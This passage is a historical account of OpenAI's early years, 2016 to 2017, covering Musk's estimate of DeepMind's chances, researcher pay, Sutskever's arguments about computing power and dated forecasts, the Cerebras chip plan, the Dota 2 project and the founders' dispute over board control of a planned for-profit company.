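On 19 February 2016, Musk sent Sutskever, Brockman and Altman the first numerical estimate of DeepMind's chances in the published emails. The probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" rose every year, he wrote. "Maybe it doesn't get past 50% in 2 to 3 years", but it would likely pass 10%, which didn't sound crazy to him "given their resources". He was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. Linking a large number of deep neural networks seemed to him like the right approach, or a key part of it.

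It isn't clear what the 10% is a probability of, because Musk's phrase "a deep mind" is a pun that he didn't define. Sutskever mentions "full human level AI" in his answer, so he at least understood the subject as roughly AGI.

The time limit is also unclear. On the most natural reading, Musk meant that DeepMind had a better than 10% chance of building a deep mind by some point between February 2018 and February 2019. If the chance was the same every year, a total of 10% means about 5% a year over two years, or 3.5% a year over three. A total of 50%, which he thought DeepMind might not reach, would require about 29% or 21% a year. But he wrote of a probability that "increases every year" and "moves past" 10%, so he may have meant that in two or three years a well-informed person would put DeepMind's chance of eventually succeeding above 10%.

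On either reading, Musk was not predicting that DeepMind would succeed. A 10% chance means he thought success unlikely, so his estimate isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. He gave no figure for February 2016 and none for OpenAI, so the email doesn't show how far behind he thought his own laboratory was. The only reason he gave for his estimate was DeepMind's resources, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the number.

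The next line in the email makes the 10% even harder to interpret. Musk wrote that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is a rule about how to act, and a person who follows it when stating odds will state them too high, so Musk may already have added a margin to his figure. The rule is sensible for a carmaker, which wastes some money if it overestimates a rival but may go bankrupt if it underestimates one. It is less safe in AI because, if haste makes an accident more likely, as the founders believed, exaggerating a rival gives a lab reason to take risks that the real rival wouldn't justify.

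Musk wanted OpenAI to hire the best people in the world rather than rush to hire weak ones. He also wanted "a high sense of urgency" and some significant achievement within six to nine months, so that key talent would "sit up and take notice".

Sutskever replied at 10:28 the same morning, disagreeing about how much remained to be done. He said that solving "concepts" would not be enough. Researchers would also have to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (applying what was learned on one task to another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn without forgetting earlier learning). He added that they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He neither accepted nor rejected Musk's odds, and gave none of his own.

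That makes four unsolved problems besides concepts, and somebody had to solve all four before DeepMind could build a deep mind. If they were independent, each would need about a 56% chance of being solved within the period for all four to have a 10% chance. A 50% chance for each gives only 6%. The problems might not be independent, though, and a single discovery might solve several of them. Musk seems to have hoped that "concepts" would do something like this. Still, anyone who accepted the list from Sutskever, the researcher of the two, had a reason to put DeepMind's chances lower than Musk did.

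He next argued that progress depended mainly on powerful ideas, which came from top people. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", he wrote, adding that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. Massive clusters of computers were "very worth getting", but they played "a less important role". (By the summer of 2017 he would think hardware much more important.) This was the encouraging part of the letter for OpenAI, because a charity could not hope to close Google's lead in machines, but a few dozen exceptional researchers could in principle work anywhere. As for Musk's deadline, he was confident of a "conventionally significant result" in six to nine months, but said that a field-altering result would take longer.

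### AlphaGo

Musk wrote down his 10% estimate when DeepMind looked especially strong. Just over three weeks earlier, on 27 January 2016, DeepMind had announced in Nature that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. In a much more famous match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Musk congratulated DeepMind on Twitter when AlphaGo won, and remarked that many experts had thought such a win was ten years away.

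DeepMind first trained a neural network for AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. The program then improved by playing against itself, and DeepMind used those games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. In a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves, using the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

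Sutskever, who thought key ideas were still missing, had himself contributed to DeepMind's best idea so far. He had helped build networks that predict Go moves while he was at Google, and he is one of the Nature paper's twenty authors.

The paper also supports what he told Musk about people and clusters. On a single machine with 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other leading Go programs. A version spread over 176 GPUs beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games. So the extra hardware made a real difference, but DeepMind's design had already put the program far ahead of its competitors. (One machine with 8 GPUs was enough to *play* at that level. Training the networks took more.)

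It is unclear how far AlphaGo should have raised anyone's estimate for AGI. It was good evidence that DeepMind could organise a large research project and finish it years before the experts expected. It was weaker evidence about Sutskever's list, because AlphaGo learned one game, with fixed rules and a clear winner, from millions of examples, and could not apply what it learned to anything else.

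### What researchers cost

If ideas come from top people, then the contest with DeepMind was largely a contest over hiring. On 21 February, two days after the exchange about odds, Brockman asked Musk and Altman for guidance on pay. OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, and he didn't feel comfortable setting them alone. He listed what he knew about the market:

| Employer | Person | Yearly pay |
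|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI | New recruits | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 in cash or stock |
| DeepMind | John Schulman (offer) | $250,000 in all |
| Google Brain | Ian Goodfellow (current pay) | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch (current pay) | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | Wojciech Zaremba (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |
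| Apple | Various | $550,000, probably plus stock |

A new recruit who earned the standard bonus would make $300,000 at OpenAI. That was 39% of what Goodfellow was earning at Google and 24% of what Facebook had offered Zaremba, who joined OpenAI anyway. OpenAI also paid interns below the market rate, $9,000 a month against about $11,000 at Google, and Brockman thought the lower pay might have lost them one.

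A recruit could take the bonus as a 0.12% stake in Y Combinator's companies. Brockman expected the stake to be worth about $750,000 in eight years, when the shares could be sold. He discounted that by 20% for each year of waiting to get $125,000, and admitted that the bigger number "sounds a lot more impressive".

DeepMind made the smallest outside offer on the list, and even the higher figure that Schulman thought he could get would only have matched OpenAI's. One offer isn't enough to establish DeepMind's pay scale, but the employers offering two to four times as much as OpenAI were Facebook and the California side of Google. DeepMind kept people by means other than pay, and Brockman called Alex Graves, one of the two scientists he most wanted, "a DeepMind loyalist".

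The other scientist was Goodfellow, whom Brockman described as the best person at Google Brain, "so Google will fight for him". Goodfellow wasn't mainly concerned with money, but he wanted to be able to buy a house near San Francisco. Brockman didn't know what would happen if Google began "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". Hassabis may have been involved in that earlier fight too. PC Gamer quotes Musk's sworn testimony from September 2025 that Page, Brin and Hassabis "did everything they could to keep Ilya".

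Musk answered Brockman shortly after midnight, writing "Let's go higher". He said they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", he wrote, and if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought it was obviously making major progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there". Twelve minutes later Brockman replied that he understood.

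Brockman had asked about Google and Facebook, and Musk answered about DeepMind. This was an odd reply to the pay figures, since DeepMind was the one competitor whose pay OpenAI could already match. It makes more sense if Musk thought that hiring any good researcher, wherever they came from, strengthened OpenAI against DeepMind. His "one mind" phrase is an accusation without evidence, like the Tolkien comparison of the previous November.

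In an email that the Tech Emails Files date to 25 February, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. He said he needed more than he had budgeted for because of "the salaries in the field" and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed. The Verge reports that Altman was to add $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. Over three years, these contributions would total $105 million, close to the figure that Musk had rejected in November because it would sound hopeless. Musk actually gave $15.4 million in 2016.

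Goodfellow joined OpenAI in March 2016 and went back to Google a year later. Tulloch had been "very close to saying yes," according to Brockman's email, but he was worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook. OpenAI could attract people at a third of their market pay, but it could not count on hiring or keeping them.

### The Puppy Bowl

Sometime in 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, and according to Digitpatrox also to Brockman, that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was "playing the Puppy Bowl". The Puppy Bowl is a television programme, broadcast on the day of the Super Bowl, in which puppies play on a small football field. Musk warned that OpenAI would be badly beaten unless it started "to step up our game dramatically".

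The press accounts give no month. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also gives only the year, and names Sutskever as the only recipient. Musk may have made the joke in February, because the Super Bowl was played on the 7th and the mood fits his other emails that month. This is a guess, since he could have made the comparison at any time of year.

The dinner is also hard to identify. The Verge's article, which Digitpatrox reposted, places it before OpenAI's founding, so it had happened at least several weeks before Musk brought it up, and possibly much earlier. Brockman testified that Musk asked at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil, but that was probably a different dinner, since Brockman mentioned only Altman and Musk as his companions. No published account reports what Hassabis said that so alarmed Musk. He may have said something about power, or simply described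 how well the research was going. The football comparison fits the second possibility better, because the Puppy Bowl is a joke about ability.

### Musk's doubts about the nonprofit

OpenAI grew in 2016. Its tax return for the year, which The Verge summarises, lists 52 employees, about $13 million in revenue, "nearly half a dozen comprehensive research papers", a conference, a new safety team and OpenAI Gym, a free set of test environments for programs that learn by trial and error. Musk had asked Jensen Huang, head of chipmaker Nvidia, to sell the team an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. In September Altman reported terms from Microsoft that would give OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million.

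Many researchers later used Gym, and it is a fair example of the "conventionally significant result" that Sutskever had promised. It was a smaller achievement than AlphaGo, however, and Musk's nine-month deadline for making the world take notice passed in November.

In December, Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his new company for connecting brains to computers, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he was concerned OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He said that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

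This message contains Musk's earliest known doubt about the nonprofit after the launch, and his reason was speed. He did not mention needing billions of dollars for computers, which in 2017 became the main argument for forming a company.

A hunger for profits does not explain DeepMind's speed well, because in 2016 it was a research laboratory funded by its parent company. It also had a five-year head start. Musk himself had not been moving quickly either. In July he had told Jared Birchall, who managed his money, that he had "very little bandwidth to think about the company". In the same exchange he was shocked to learn that his first quarterly donation had not gone out when it was due, because OpenAI had no legal entity ready to receive it.

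Brockman's pay figures suggest a better argument for the same conclusion. Google was paying Goodfellow 78% of his income in stock, and much of Tulloch's pay at Facebook was also stock. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to give, so it was offering people stakes in Y Combinator and SpaceX, whose value did not depend on whether OpenAI's research succeeded. Altman had at first thought it good to keep the researchers' rewards independent of what they built, but this also meant that OpenAI could not promise anyone a fortune for beating DeepMind.

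Musk sent his doubts to Neuralink, and in the published emails he does not raise them with his OpenAI partners that winter. He put it differently to Brockman in July 2017, saying that the nonprofit had been "def the right one early on" and might no longer be, according to a summary that Brockman sent Zilis that night and OpenAI later published.

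## 2017: measuring Google's lead in computing power

Over the summer of 2017, the main focus of the contest with Google shifted from hiring to hardware. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than ideas. In June 2017 he told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs to be able to finish its projects "even in theory".

OpenAI's researchers had begun to worry about computing power before that. In September 2016, while negotiating with Microsoft, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had first hoped only for donated spare computing time, but the team "wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". Musk said Microsoft's request for publicity made him feel "nauseous", and he wanted "No certainty either way. No contract." Microsoft then dropped the publicity terms and offered $50 million of computing, and Musk agreed, according to the *OpenAI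 Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

### One large experiment or many small ones

On the night of 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of what he planned as fortnightly updates. OpenAI published it in December 2024. It opens with an argument about computing:

1. A laboratory can use a cluster to run one big experiment quickly, or to run many experiments side by side.
2. About 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly.
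3. In the past, a large cluster could only run more experiments. It could not make any single one faster.
4. So Google's machines gave it little advantage, and a university laboratory could compete.
5. Researchers could now combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time.
6. So the smallest cluster with which a laboratory could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

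The third step depends on how a neural network learns. Training is a long series of small corrections, each starting from the result of the one before. If 100 machines share the work, they have to exchange their results after every correction, which can easily take more time than sharing the work saves.

Suppose an experiment takes a week on one machine, and a university has one machine while Google has 100. Under the old conditions, both wait a week for results. Google gets 100 results, which is useful for comparing settings chosen in advance, but its researchers can't build on them until the second week. After ten weeks, both groups have completed ten rounds of experiments. If Google can use all 100 machines on one experiment, it gets the result in under two hours. Or it can spend the whole week on a training run 100 times larger, which would take the university almost two years.

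Sutskever didn't explain where the 95% came from, so it is best read as a strong opinion. He also made the change sound more sudden than it was. In July he wrote that there had been no way to use many GPUs together "until very recently", but DeepMind had already trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs at once before the match in Seoul. His better evidence was a new paper in which Facebook's researchers trained an image-recognition network on up to 256 GPUs, and the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. As he noted, this took a specially built cluster with very fast connections. A laboratory therefore couldn't catch up just by buying a lot of cheap GPUs.

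He also cited OpenAI's own project to teach a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the program's networks were "extremely small" and it was learning only a simplified two-player version of the game. For the full five-against-five game, he expected to run fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger.

Musk thanked him 13 minutes later for "a great update". The next morning he asked for the cheapest way to make sure that computing power "is not a constraint".

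### Seven to ten days

Sutskever gave a more general theory in his letter of 12 July, "The business of building AGI". He wrote that people think AI is hard because clever people have failed at it for a long time. But he argued that the previous five years had shown that one of the oldest and simplest ideas, neural networks, had been right all along and needed only modern hardware. He thought all the past failures "may have been caused by computers being too slow".

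He then claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and called this "a statement about human psychology more than about AI". He argued that researchers can't keep everything about a longer experiment in their heads and improve it, and that when an experiment takes less time, they make the model bigger until training takes about a week.

The range is roughly right but oversimplified. AlexNet, which Sutskever helped create, trained for five to six days on two GPUs. The translation network he built at Google in 2014 took about ten days. AlphaGo's first network, which learned to predict human moves, took around three weeks.

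The exact number of days doesn't matter much to the argument, however. If researchers won't wait much longer than ten days, the largest model they can try depends on how many chips they have. In ten days a laboratory with 600 GPUs can do 6,000 GPU-days of training, and one with 100,000 can do a million. Waiting three months would give the smaller laboratory only nine times as much training, which isn't enough to close the gap.

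Sutskever still believed that ideas were missing. In 2016 he had listed unsupervised learning, transfer learning and lifetime learning. In 2017 he asked how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another, how to make it curious, how to train it to find underlying causes as a scientist does, and how to make it adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he had changed his mind about how researchers would find the answers. He had thought in 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people, but he now thought, based on history, that somebody would find the right algorithms "given enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7–10 days".

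He compared this to particle physics, writing that physicists would quickly work out how the universe works if they had a big enough accelerator. This is an optimistic view of physics, since nobody knows how big the accelerator would have to be. The same uncertainty about scale makes the theory about AI difficult to test, because a believer can blame any failure on computers that were still too slow. The history he relied on also includes only problems that faster computers did help to solve.

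The new theory was less comforting for OpenAI than the old one. Researchers might accept lower pay to work for a nonprofit, but OpenAI had to pay the same price for chips as anyone else.

### Who had the GPUs

The same letter compares the hardware of the leading laboratories:

| Laboratory | GPUs | Multiple of OpenAI's 600 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 | 167 | Estimate |
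| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 | Estimate |
| DeepMind, for AlphaGo | 5,000, rented from Brain | 8 | Not given |
| DeepMind, for exploratory research | 50 per researcher | Unknown | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2017 | 600 | 1 | Its own count |
| OpenAI, wanted "ASAP" | 5,000 | 8 | Plan |

Sutskever knew OpenAI's figures. He introduced the others with "We estimate" and didn't explain how he and his colleagues had arrived at them. He had worked at Google Brain, but he had left a year and a half earlier and expected hardware to improve tenfold every year, so what he knew from his time there could have been out of date. The DeepMind figures are oddly specific for guesses, so somebody may have given them to him. He used the word "apparently" to mark as hearsay the claim that people running neural networks at Brain used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind.

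He wrote that Brain had "an order of magnitude or two more GPUs than anyone", meaning 10 to 100 times more, but by his own estimates it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook.

The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of Google's computing power, because Google designed its own chips for neural networks, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In May 2017 it announced a second generation that could train networks as well as run them. Sutskever mentions TPUs later in the letter but leaves them out of the comparison. So even if his figure for Brain overstates its number of GPUs, it could still understate Google's computing power. GPUs vary in power, too. The clusters that Microsoft offered OpenAI in 2016 used the K80, a chip from 2014 that was already well behind the newest ones.

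In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play practice games against itself and 64 newer ones to train its network. The match with Sutskever's estimate of 5,000 may be a coincidence, since the program and the chips were different, but it does make 5,000 a believable size for a large DeepMind project. AlphaGo had needed only 176 GPUs to play at full strength, so a project with 5,000 chips would have used nearly all of them for training.

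If Sutskever's numbers were about right, the hardware lead belonged to Google Brain much more than to DeepMind. DeepMind had rented a twentieth of Brain's chips for its most famous project. At 50 GPUs per researcher, DeepMind would have needed another 1,900 researchers to match Brain's GPU count, far more than it had.

By the same figures, OpenAI could catch up with DeepMind in computing power. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017 and about 11 GPUs for each. Sutskever wanted 80 employees by January 2018. With 5,000 GPUs, OpenAI would then have more than 60 per employee, compared with DeepMind's 50. His planned cluster was also as large as the one DeepMind had supposedly rented for AlphaGo.

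This fit poorly with Musk's view of the rivalry. His emails of 2015 and 2016 are mainly about DeepMind, but the daunting competitor on hardware was Google Brain, whose leaders hardly appear in the correspondence. He could still have argued that the distinction didn't matter, because Google owned both laboratories and could give Brain's chips to DeepMind whenever it wanted.

### What it would cost to catch up

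Sutskever estimated that going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for a year. That is about $2,700 for each new GPU, and $1,000 to $1,200 a year to run each of the 5,000. The total of $17–18 million was more than Musk had given in all of 2016.

At the same price, OpenAI could have matched Brain's estimated 100,000 GPUs for about $270 million, plus $100–120 million a year to run them. The $1 billion the founders had announced in 2015 would have covered the purchase and six years of running costs. But they had raised only a small part of it, and Google would have kept adding computing power.

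Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, but that it had "reason to believe" AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He didn't give the reason. Ten billion dollars would have bought about 3.7 million GPUs at his July price, or 37 times the 100,000 he thought Brain had. If OpenAI had spent $12 million in the first year and five times as much each year as the year before, its total spending would have reached $9.4 billion after five years.

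In its 2024 post, OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, but the two letters it quotes as evidence are from June and July. In June, Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs without naming a price. A figure in the billions first appears in the July letter, as an upper limit.

### The dated forecasts

Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He expected this not because transistors were shrinking but because companies were building new chips to take advantage of the way neural networks, like the brain, do many simple things at once. Four years of tenfold growth would make the hardware 10,000 times faster. Under Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, that number would quadruple in the same period.

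He based several other forecasts on this one, and added some short-term promises about OpenAI's own work:

| Written in 2017 | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | OpenAI will "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered to fool a neural network | End of August 2017 |
| 20 July | A physical robot hand will solve a Rubik's cube, as a simulated one already could | September 2017 |
| 12 June | OpenAI's robot hand will do at least one of three things: solve the cube single-handed, spin a pen, or rotate Chinese balls | December 2017 |
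| 12 July | Robotics will be "completely solved" | July 2020 |
| 12 July | AI will prove a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 |
| 12 July | AIs will consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 |
| 12 July | There will be convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person | July 2020 |
| 12 July | An overnight experiment will use enough computing power to have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest |
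| 12 July | Researchers will find that algorithm | Two to four years later, so 2023–2025 at the earliest |

The forecasts are more precise than Musk's 2016 remark about DeepMind "creating a deep mind", because most of them include an event and a date, but none includes a probability. The last two are also weaker than they look, because "in as little as four years" is the earliest date that Sutskever considered realistic, and an "actual chance" could be small.

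He made these forecasts for the whole field and didn't predict that DeepMind or anyone else would get there first. But if progress depends on hardware, the laboratory with the most hardware will probably get there first, and in July 2017 he thought that was Brain.

In January 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI should become less open "as we get closer to building AI". That advice also fits badly with the image of waking up to AGI, because a laboratory that might get AGI overnight can't count on noticing that it is close.

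### The plan for an "overwhelming hardware advantage"

If chips improve tenfold every year, old ones soon lose their value. At that rate, Brain's lead of 167 to 1 over OpenAI equaled a little over two years of progress. A competitor could therefore hope to overtake Google by being the first, or the only one, to get the next kind of chip, as Sutskever proposed. One item on his list of OpenAI's needs was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

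Sutskever had two candidates. The first was a four-chip card that someone, whose name OpenAI blacked out, had said he could build within two years. Sutskever considered the card equivalent to a third-generation TPU, and thought that enough of them would make OpenAI almost Google's equal. The second was from Cerebras, a young Californian company that was designing a single chip the size of a whole wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers normally cut into hundreds of chips. This design suited the argument of his June letter, because moving data between separate chips was much of the difficulty in running one large experiment. He thought it was far better than both the card and Google's chips, and that exclusive access to it would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

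He added the condition "if they're real". Cerebras had nothing to sell in 2017 and didn't publicly show its first chip until 2019.

Brockman and Sutskever discussed the idea with Musk on 13 July, and Brockman sent Zilis a summary that night. On GPUs, Musk had "said do what we need to do". On Cerebras, they had talked about a "reverse merger", which usually means one in which the company formally taken over ends up in charge. Brockman didn't explain how this would work for a charity. The conversation had "turned into talking about structure", he wrote, and it was then that Musk told them a nonprofit might no longer be the right form.

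A week later Sutskever listed the next steps as designing a for-profit structure, negotiating merger terms with Cerebras, and "more due diligence with Cerebras". On 21 July Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and suggested this was another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and set out three stages for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, an "AI research + hardware for-profit" from 2018, and eventually a government project, which he dated "when: ??".

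The plan depended on Musk for more than his money. In August Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that they were confident about the software but not the hardware, and hoped Musk could spend some time on it. In September they wrote that Musk would probably make any purchase of Cerebras through Tesla, and objected that Tesla's first duty was to its shareholders. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* notes that it is not clear how far the talks got. The merger never happened. In an email on New Year's Day 2018, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits, Sutskever still thanked Musk for pushing OpenAI to build its own hardware.

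In 2015 OpenAI's founders had wanted to spread AI so widely that no one could dominate with it, but now they hoped for exclusive access to the best chip. The essay that Hassabis had recommended contains a respectable argument for this, that a careful laboratory needs a big lead. Sutskever seems to have had something similar in mind, since he wrote of "safe AGI" and of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". But in the parts of the letter that OpenAI left legible, he doesn't explain what OpenAI would do with its lead.

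At least two of the founders had also invested in Cerebras. The trial revealed that Altman owned about 89,000 shares and Brockman about 78,000, according to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving*. Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras* dates both investments to 2017 and reports that neither man told Musk. If so, both stood to gain personally from a merger, although Sutskever made the technical case for it in the letters.

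OpenAI eventually got Cerebras's chips without owning the company. According to Cerebras, the two companies' teams had "met frequently since 2017". In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the price at more than $10 billion, which exceeds Sutskever's upper estimate for all the hardware that AGI would need.

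### An algorithm for DeepMind

Sutskever's update to Musk on 20 July included some better news about the rivalry. DeepMind had just released videos of simulated bodies that taught themselves to run and to jump over obstacles. He said DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" and had acknowledged this in its technical papers.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a way of training a program by trial and error. It limits how far the program's behaviour can change at each correction, so that one lucky or unlucky attempt doesn't ruin what the program has learned. DeepMind had used an older version. John Schulman, whom DeepMind had once tried to hire, was PPO's lead author.

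DeepMind had several times OpenAI's computing power and still chose to use PPO, one of OpenAI's methods, so OpenAI was clearly not "hopeless" on ideas. Sutskever reported this to Musk as progress, and it probably was useful advertising for recruits. But he had written eight days earlier that hardware decides which breakthroughs are possible. If he was right, a good published algorithm is most useful to whoever has the most chips, and DeepMind got PPO for free.

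### Dota 2 as an answer to AlphaGo

OpenAI needed a success that the public would notice, as AlphaGo had been for DeepMind, and it chose Dota 2. In this game two teams of five fight over a map in real time, and unlike Go players, they can't see everything their opponents do. OpenAI began with the one-on-one version. Its program learned mostly through self-play, by competing against copies of itself. In June Sutskever called this "magical", because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the challenge never runs out. In his view, self-play gets "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. He considered self-play a key path to AGI.

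Like OpenAI's Dota program, AlphaGo had improved through self-play. OpenAI's plan for presenting the Dota result also resembled DeepMind's presentation of AlphaGo, though Sutskever didn't describe Dota as a reply to AlphaGo in his letters of June and July. On 13 July Musk and Brockman agreed to announce the result around The International, the game's world championship, and Musk suggested playing the best player from the winning team. In January 2018 Brockman named DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program as the two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years.

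Progress was quick, though slightly slower than Sutskever predicted. On 12 June he expected to "solve" the one-against-one game in a month. A month later the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who was among the top 30 in North America, but people could still defeat it "by playing weirdly". On 20 July he reported that this no longer worked and gave himself another month to beat all humans. On 11 August, according to OpenAI, the program beat the world's best players.

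Brockman's comparison with DeepMind was still flattering to OpenAI. AlphaGo had mastered the full game of Go, which people had studied for more than two thousand years, while OpenAI's program had mastered only a side version of Dota. Sutskever himself estimated that the full version of Dota would need experiments at least ten times larger.

At 9:17 on the evening of the win, Musk asked the others to meet or speak the next afternoon. He wrote that it was time to "make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event".

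## August and September 2017: the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" and the dispute over control

After the Dota win, Musk wanted to discuss the "next step", which was to form a company. According to Sutskever's testimony, reported in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, donations were unlikely to pay for the hardware in his July letter, and the consensus was to create a for-profit. Musk offered a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco as a meeting place, and warned of "party carnage".

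The founders spent the next six weeks arguing about who would control the company. Musk first suggested that he should have 90% of the shares, according to Altman's testimony in Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. Altman added that the demand "then softened, but it always was a majority", according to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk wanted 90 percent of OpenAI*. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the others proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who invested more cash. Zilis counted more than 20 versions of the plan.

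### Zilis's seven questions

On the last weekend of August, Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis what was still bothering them. She sent Musk a summary at 12:01 a.m. on Monday 28 August, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce. She said she wasn't advocating any of it.

| Question | What Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis |
|---|---|
| How much control does Musk need at first? | They wondered whether everyone else, perhaps including a wider board, could overrule him if they all disagreed with him |
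| How long would it last? | Two to three years, after which others must be guaranteed a share of the power |
| How much time would he spend on OpenAI? | They didn't know whether he meant one hour a week or ten |
| What would he do with that time? | They wanted his help generally, and most of all with hardware |
| How should time relate to control? | More of both or less of both, but not more control for less time |
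| Who gets which shares? | Brockman leaned towards an equal split, and they thought the employees' portion was too small |
| How much money should the company raise? | Much more than $100 million, since the data centre alone would cost that |

Zilis called only the second point non-negotiable. They wanted "an ironclad agreement" that no single person would hold absolute control of AGI once it existed, and it had to hold whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. But Zilis thought they would accept Musk having "near full control" in the early years if he gave OpenAI five to ten hours a week.

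They tied Musk's control to the time he spent on OpenAI because they feared he would make decisions without knowing enough about the work. Brockman was harsher at the trial, testifying that Musk "did not and does not know AI" and that they hadn't expected him to spend the time needed to get good at it.

Musk replied to Zilis seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage the two men to go and start a company.

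The founders also met in person in late August. Most of what is known about that meeting comes from Brockman's testimony. Musk had just given his co-founders Tesla cars, which Brockman took as an attempt to win their favor, and Sutskever had brought a painting of a Tesla as a present. Brockman and Sutskever proposed shared control. Musk thought for several minutes, said "I decline", and came round the table so fast that Brockman expected to be hit. Musk took the painting and asked Brockman and Sutskever when they would leave OpenAI.

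*'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'* reports that Musk said he would stop funding the nonprofit until Brockman and Sutskever quit, while LBC reports that he said he would withhold new money until they settled matters. Zilis phoned them that night "to say it's not over".

Musk did stop his quarterly payments. Later in August his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him he had held back the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes, according to Field's list of exhibits. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

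### Who would own the company

In September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a table of shares. In a version that Birchall tidied up for Musk, Musk had 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had 11.01% each. The remaining 15.77% was apparently for employees, whom the table lists by name with a proposed amount for each.

The two men who objected to Musk's control were willing to let him own more than half of the company. Musk still wasn't satisfied. He answered one of their share proposals that month with "Guys, you are pushing too hard here", though it isn't certain that this was the same table. He may have objected to the size of their own stakes. In August Zilis had expected each of them to settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's holding, and 11.01% is more than a fifth of it.

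On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. The online archive swaps the two speakers, but OpenAI's attribution is more likely to be right, because the speaker refers to "your overrule provision", which was Brockman and Sutskever's idea. OpenAI says Musk explained on one call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.20% stake would be worth that much if the company were worth about $156 billion.

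In the same chat, Brockman asked what a given percentage of the shares was good for if "all the power rests with the board". Under the terms they were discussing, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more.

### The arithmetic of the board

Sutskever then suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others. With three votes out of six, Musk could have blocked any decision but could not have made one alone.

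Musk replied on 13 September that he wanted four board seats for the first round of investors, in which he would hold a "supermajority". The holders of ordinary shares would elect three more directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". New directors would include important investors and independent people with technical knowledge and good morals.

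Musk's four votes out of seven would be 57%, a majority. Out of 16, they would be 25%, which he called his "min comfort level". The four founders together would then have seven of the 16 votes, or 44%, so the newcomers could outvote them.

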